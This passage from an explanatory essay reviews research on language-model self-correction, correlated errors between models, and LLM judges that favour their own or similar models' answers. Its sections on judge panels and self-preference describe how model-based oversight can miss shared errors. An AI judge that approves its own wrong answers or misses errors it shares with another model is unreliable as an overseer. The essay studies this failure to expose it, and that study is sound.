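Tsui traces the blind spot to the data used in post-training. Instruction-tuning datasets mostly contain polished answers. In five of the ones Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. (These words have other uses, and the reasoning examples are much longer, so the counts are only a rough measure of correction.)

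This gives a plausible mechanism for the original claim. In polished text, a correction almost never follows a finished answer, so a model that fits this text well will learn that a correction is very unlikely there. Fitting the same data better would not help, because the data contain almost no such corrections. Here the framing is the assumption that whatever the model has already written is right.

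The same mechanism suggests that training on corrections could help. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections. When the model's own reply contained an error in a school arithmetic solution, the rate at which it reached the right answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking.

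On average, the fine-tuning reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, but this figure slightly overstates the improvement because part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message rather than better at correcting its own. Its accuracy at correcting user errors in school arithmetic fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *First Try Matters*. For each of 6,000 mathematics problems, they collected two solutions from a reasoning model, one in which the model corrected a wrong first answer and one in which its first answer was right and it only confirmed it. They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on different mixtures of the two kinds.

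The mixture of successful corrections and confirmations in the training data made almost no difference to how often the models corrected their own errors. After a wrong answer, a Llama model trained only on corrections got its next answer right 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for one trained only on confirmations. For Qwen, the figures were 3.6% and 4.1%.

These two results may be compatible. All of Kang and colleagues' training examples contained some checking, so all their models could learn to check their work, whereas Tsui's model had rarely checked its work before. Tsui also used planted errors that the model already had the knowledge to reject. Models may learn to start checking much more easily than they learn to recognise their own misunderstandings.

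Developers can also train models specifically to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to verify their own solutions, and the models, including small ones, became much more accurate at this. They also became better at judging other models' solutions and needed fewer tokens to solve problems. Models trained only to produce solutions improved little at verification, and some got worse, so getting better at answering doesn't automatically make a model better at checking.

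### Whether reflection changes answers

Reasoning models often reach a possible answer, write something like "let me double-check", and continue for many more paragraphs before the user sees an answer. Kang and colleagues measured the effect of this extra text in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every possible answer in the text, and treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

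Over 90% of the models' reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would seem more useful.

The figure of 90% makes reflection look less useful than it is, because the first answer is usually right on these problems and should be confirmed. The share of wrong answers that get corrected is a better measure. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a possible answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the method detected those answers correctly, reflection normally corrects, on balance, about a fifth of the 19.1% that would otherwise be wrong. Stopping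 early shortened the output by about 30%, so a user might still prefer it for easy questions.

Real corrections can be very rare after a model's first answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's later checks corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections changed only the format. Most of the checking repeated earlier reasoning. Models also often started again without identifying why the previous attempt had failed, so little kept them from repeating the mistake.

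Reasoning models do more of their useful checking before they reach an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) broke 1,260 pieces of model reasoning into small steps and labelled how the steps related to each other. They found that reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per problem and the whole answer about 6 times. When a check led a model to contradict an earlier step, the new step was more likely to be correct than the old one, and the model was more likely to use it to reach a correct final answer.

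*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that most checks during reasoning also just confirm earlier results. This and Lee and colleagues' result about accuracy can both be true, because their result concerns only the checks that changed something. If 17 of 19 checks find nothing wrong and the other two each fix a mistake, the model may have reached the right answer because of those two.

The selection problem limits self-correction too. A reasoning model removes many of the errors it can detect before it gives its first answer, and the remaining errors are ones its checks missed. Further checks of the same kind will therefore find fewer errors, even if the model is just as good at checking. This may also be why Tie and colleagues found little benefit from adding self-correction methods to DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from a reasoning model to verify its work.

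Reflection can be useful in training even though it seldom changes answers. Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions that contained between one and six possible answers, keeping the total amount of text constant. Models trained on solutions with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one model with 7 billion parameters, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by only 0.1. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions show a model several ways to approach a problem. Some of the improvement could also come from better checking of intermediate steps, which their method counts as part of the first answer.

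The errors that survive this checking are the best place to look for closure, but tests so far have been too short to establish it. Even Yang and colleagues stopped after five rounds. A stronger test would collect wrong answers that a reasoning model had confirmed, then have the model check each one hundreds of times, starting fresh each time and with the request worded in different ways. If the answers it never rejected shared an assumption, for example that everyone who asks about a train wants to catch it, that would be good evidence of closure.

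## Whether a critic shares the errors of the model it checks

Repeated checks can only suggest closure, but a mathematical argument is meant to prove it. According to this argument, a critic with the same parameters and training data as the generator (the model that wrote the answer) adds no new information about the truth, so it can't expose an error built into both.

### The argument from information

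Let Θ be the truth about some question, E the evidence available to the model, and Y everything that the model and its critics write. If Y depends on the truth only through E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls this the no-minting principle, because writing more reports about the same evidence can't create more evidence. *Odds Law* (2026) applies it to checking. Any number of verifiers that work from the same evidence can do no better, even together, than the best decision based on that evidence.

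The inequality is correct, but it compares the critic with the best possible use of the evidence, and a model's first answer may fall far short of that. Solving a sudoku adds no information to the starting clues, which already determine the full grid, but people still have to work through the puzzle to find the solution.

Suppose an early guidebook misprinted the opening date of a bridge as 1891 instead of 1881, and every later text copied the mistake. Someone asks a model how old the bridge was in 2020, and it answers 119. A critic with the same parameters can redo the subtraction and get 129, because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the first answer. But the bridge was 139 years old, and the critic won't discover this by checking the date, because it can only compare the misprint with copies of it.

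### Where checking is easier than producing

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the useful kind of self-checking "sharpening". A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer may take an impractically long search. Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers to a question and kept the most probable one. This often gave better results than choosing the most likely token at each step. The extra computation helped because the models already tended to give right answers higher probabilities.

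Sharpening would not help with the bridge. If the model gives 1891 a probability of 0.9, choosing the most probable of 50 answers will produce 1891 almost every time.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from checking their own answers. They had base models write 128 answers to each question, score every answer, and keep those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is

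gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

and the table gives it, in percentage points, for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

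Checking hardly helped models of any size with trivia. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could check one well enough to benefit.

On school mathematics, with some methods of checking, the gap grew with the computation used in pretraining when measured as a share of the possible improvement. This counts against the original claim, since models with more pretraining were better critics of their own work. (Computation combines model size with length of training, so the result can't separate the two.)

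Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers they had kept, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. After this training, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each but fewer when given many, perhaps because their checks had rejected rare but correct answers.

The result on trivia depends on how well a model has learned the facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than recall. A critic can therefore recognise a correct answer that a generator with the same parameters can't yet produce.

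Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers in the training sentences. The models switched to producing the new answer, but they still confirmed the old one too when asked about it. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong. Here the generator was right but the critic's standard was faulty, so such a critic would approve an outdated answer if somebody else supplied it.

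### Errors that a critic cannot see

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong. A critic catches 80% of those errors and never flags a right answer, and the model fixes every error the critic catches. Then 2% of the answers are still wrong.

Now suppose half of the errors rest on an assumption the critic shares, so it misses all of them, but it catches 80% of the other half. The missed errors make up 5% of the answers from the first half and 1% from the second, so 6% of the answers are still wrong.

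If several critics share the assumption but otherwise make their mistakes independently, the share of wrong answers left is

remaining = e · [ b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^m ]

where e is the original error rate, b is the invisible share of the errors, s is the share of visible errors that each critic catches, and m is the number of critics.

| Number of critics | No invisible errors | Half of the errors invisible |
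|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 5.00% |

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a similar floor on the error rate. Adding critics with the same blind spot can't push the rate below that floor, but new evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks can, because they expose some of the errors those critics can't detect.

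The critic's approval also means less than it seems to. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after approval = odds before × P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

Before the critic checks an answer, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. If the critic approves every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, its approval raises the odds to 45 to 1. If it approves 60% of wrong ones, its approval raises them only to 15 to 1. When an answer depends on an assumption the model and critic share, the critic approves it whether it is right or wrong, so the odds stay the same.

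### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

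The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points.

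To study this trend, researchers have to remove the agreement that comes from two models both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. For questions with n options, the chance agreement is

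p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

On questions with four options, two independent models would agree 81.3% of the time if each is right 90% of the time, and 33.3% of the time if each is right half the time. If the more accurate pair actually agrees on 85% of questions and the less accurate pair on 47%, κ is about 0.20 for both, so the two pairs are about equally similar after correcting for chance agreement.

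Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ rose clearly with accuracy, so the trend doesn't come from accurate models agreeing on right answers. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

The formula still assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If a question about the capital of Australia offers Sydney, Perth and Hobart as wrong answers, two independent learners who get it wrong will probably both say Sydney. Accurate models may also make most of their errors on questions with one very tempting wrong option, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce matching errors, because two accurate models would both give the true answer and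 be marked wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for tempting options by measuring how often all the other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. This shows whether two models are unusually alike. But if every model makes the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as chance and so removes the errors that matter most for closure. Human answers would be a better baseline, if the people had not learned the mistake from the same sources.

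More accurate models can have a larger overlap in their errors and still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 45% of those, or 13.5% of all questions. If two strong models are both wrong on 7% and give the same wrong answer on 75% of those, they share an error on about 5% of all questions. The strong pair would be more reliable overall, but each model would be less useful for finding the other's remaining errors.

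### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers and sometimes combine the votes of several judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) showed 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models that are now fairly old and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

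The effective number of independent votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all the judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and judges from different companies made nearly as similar errors as judges from the same company.

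Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison can't reveal errors that most people share, because the majority's answer counts as correct.

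In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a weaker average correlation of 0.21 among ten other judges, so the ten together count as about 3.5 independent votes. Accurate judges from leading developers shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This matches the trend Kim's and Goel's groups found on leaderboards.

Forecasts show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because if two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even though neither made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

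### Whether models favour their own text

A model that reviews its own work might approve an error because it prefers its own writing. Early tests counted how often a model acting as a judge chose its own answer, but a judge that writes better answers should choose them more often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent measure of quality, called a gold judgment, from the score the judge gives its own answer.

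Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that when a judge can't answer a question, it may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself.

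Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction, though more remained in the larger models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when each judge compared a wrong answer with a better one.

| Judge's parameters | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Points above the figure for other models' wrong answers |
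|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 |

This supports the idea that larger models can be worse at rejecting their own errors, though the pattern was less regular on mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter model also had only 50 wrong answers to judge. Its wrong answers may have been more convincing than those of the other models, but the results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues compared models only with others of similar ability.

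The middle column matters more than the last one for users who rely on self-review, because they end up with a wrong answer whether the judge fails to recognise a better one or favours its own. When a better answer was available, these judges put more than half of their probability on their own wrong answer, mostly because they did not recognise the better one.

Recent studies disagree about whether hiding the author reduces a model's preference for its own output. Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so writing style couldn't affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

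In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. The answers were ordinary text, so a judge could have responded to a familiar style or to claims it would also make. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to the probability a judge assigns to a text. If that is the cause, hiding the author's name won't make the judge impartial.

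Judges also favour other models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the study controlled for accuracy.

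Shared errors can produce this effect without favouritism. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It will also mark down a more accurate model for correct answers that the judge would have got wrong.

### What each source of correction adds

A useful critic must either make better use of the existing evidence or bring evidence that the generator didn't have. The table compares several sources by the new information they bring.

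| Source of correction | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | More computation, but no new evidence | Any false belief in its parameters |
| Another model | Different training examples, design and random choices | Errors in the texts that both models learned from |
| A model trained on different sources | Evidence that the first model never had | Assumptions common to both sets of sources |
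| Running a program | What the program actually does | Whether the program answers the right question |
| Measurement | A fact about the world | Anything that nobody thought to measure |
| People | Their own observations and aims | Assumptions that all of those people share |

There is good evidence that a model can learn more from another model when their errors differ. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models that had specialised in each task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been least alike. Differences in accuracy explained part of this relationship, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them.

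A critic's strength matters as well as how much it differs from the model it checks. Song and colleagues found that stronger verifiers gave larger gains with the same generator, and that a given verifier gave smaller gains when the generator was stronger. A weaker model therefore can't always improve a stronger one's answers by checking them, even if it has learned from different data.

A second model is unlikely to catch the bridge's misprinted date if it learned from the same guidebooks. A model trained on newspapers from 1881 could find the mistake, and so could a person who reads the date carved on the bridge. Running a program would confirm that 2020 − 1891 is 129 but wouldn't reveal that 1891 is the wrong year.

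In the opening example of the man who wants to miss his train, a program would confirm that 9:25 is fifteen minutes before 9:40. It might pass a test written by someone who assumed that he wanted to catch the train. The missing information is what the man wants, which he can state in one sentence. Asking a hundred other people what travellers usually want would only reinforce the wrong assumption.

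Agreement between sources doesn't show how much new information they contain. Bara describes three analysts who each predict that a company will fail, one from its accounts, one from its bank payments and one from interviews with its suppliers. Three other analysts could make the same prediction after all reading the same credit report. Bara proves that no method that uses only the predictions can reliably tell these cases apart.

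Bara had a language model write reports on invented documents, then combined the reports as if each were independent evidence. With one report, the combined estimate's stated range contained the truth 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it did only 26% of the time, because the range had become far too narrow. The problem went away when the same number of reports drew on 16 independent pieces of evidence.

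Reading the same document again can still help, up to a limit. If the document's own error has variance d, each reading adds an error with variance r, and the reading errors have correlation γ, the average of m readings has variance

d + r · [ γ + (1 − γ)/m ]

With d and r both equal to 1, a single reading has variance 2. Many independent readings would bring this down toward 1, the variance due to error in the document itself. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the model's reading errors, so even unlimited readings would only reduce the variance to 1.72.

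New evidence also can't guarantee that anyone will find an error in a framing that all the sources share. A check exposes a false assumption only if its result depends on whether the assumption is true, and someone has to choose to run that check. If nobody doubts the date of the bridge, nobody has a reason to read the inscription. Someone may still find the error by accident, such as an engineer who notices the date 1881 on a girder while inspecting the bridge for rust.
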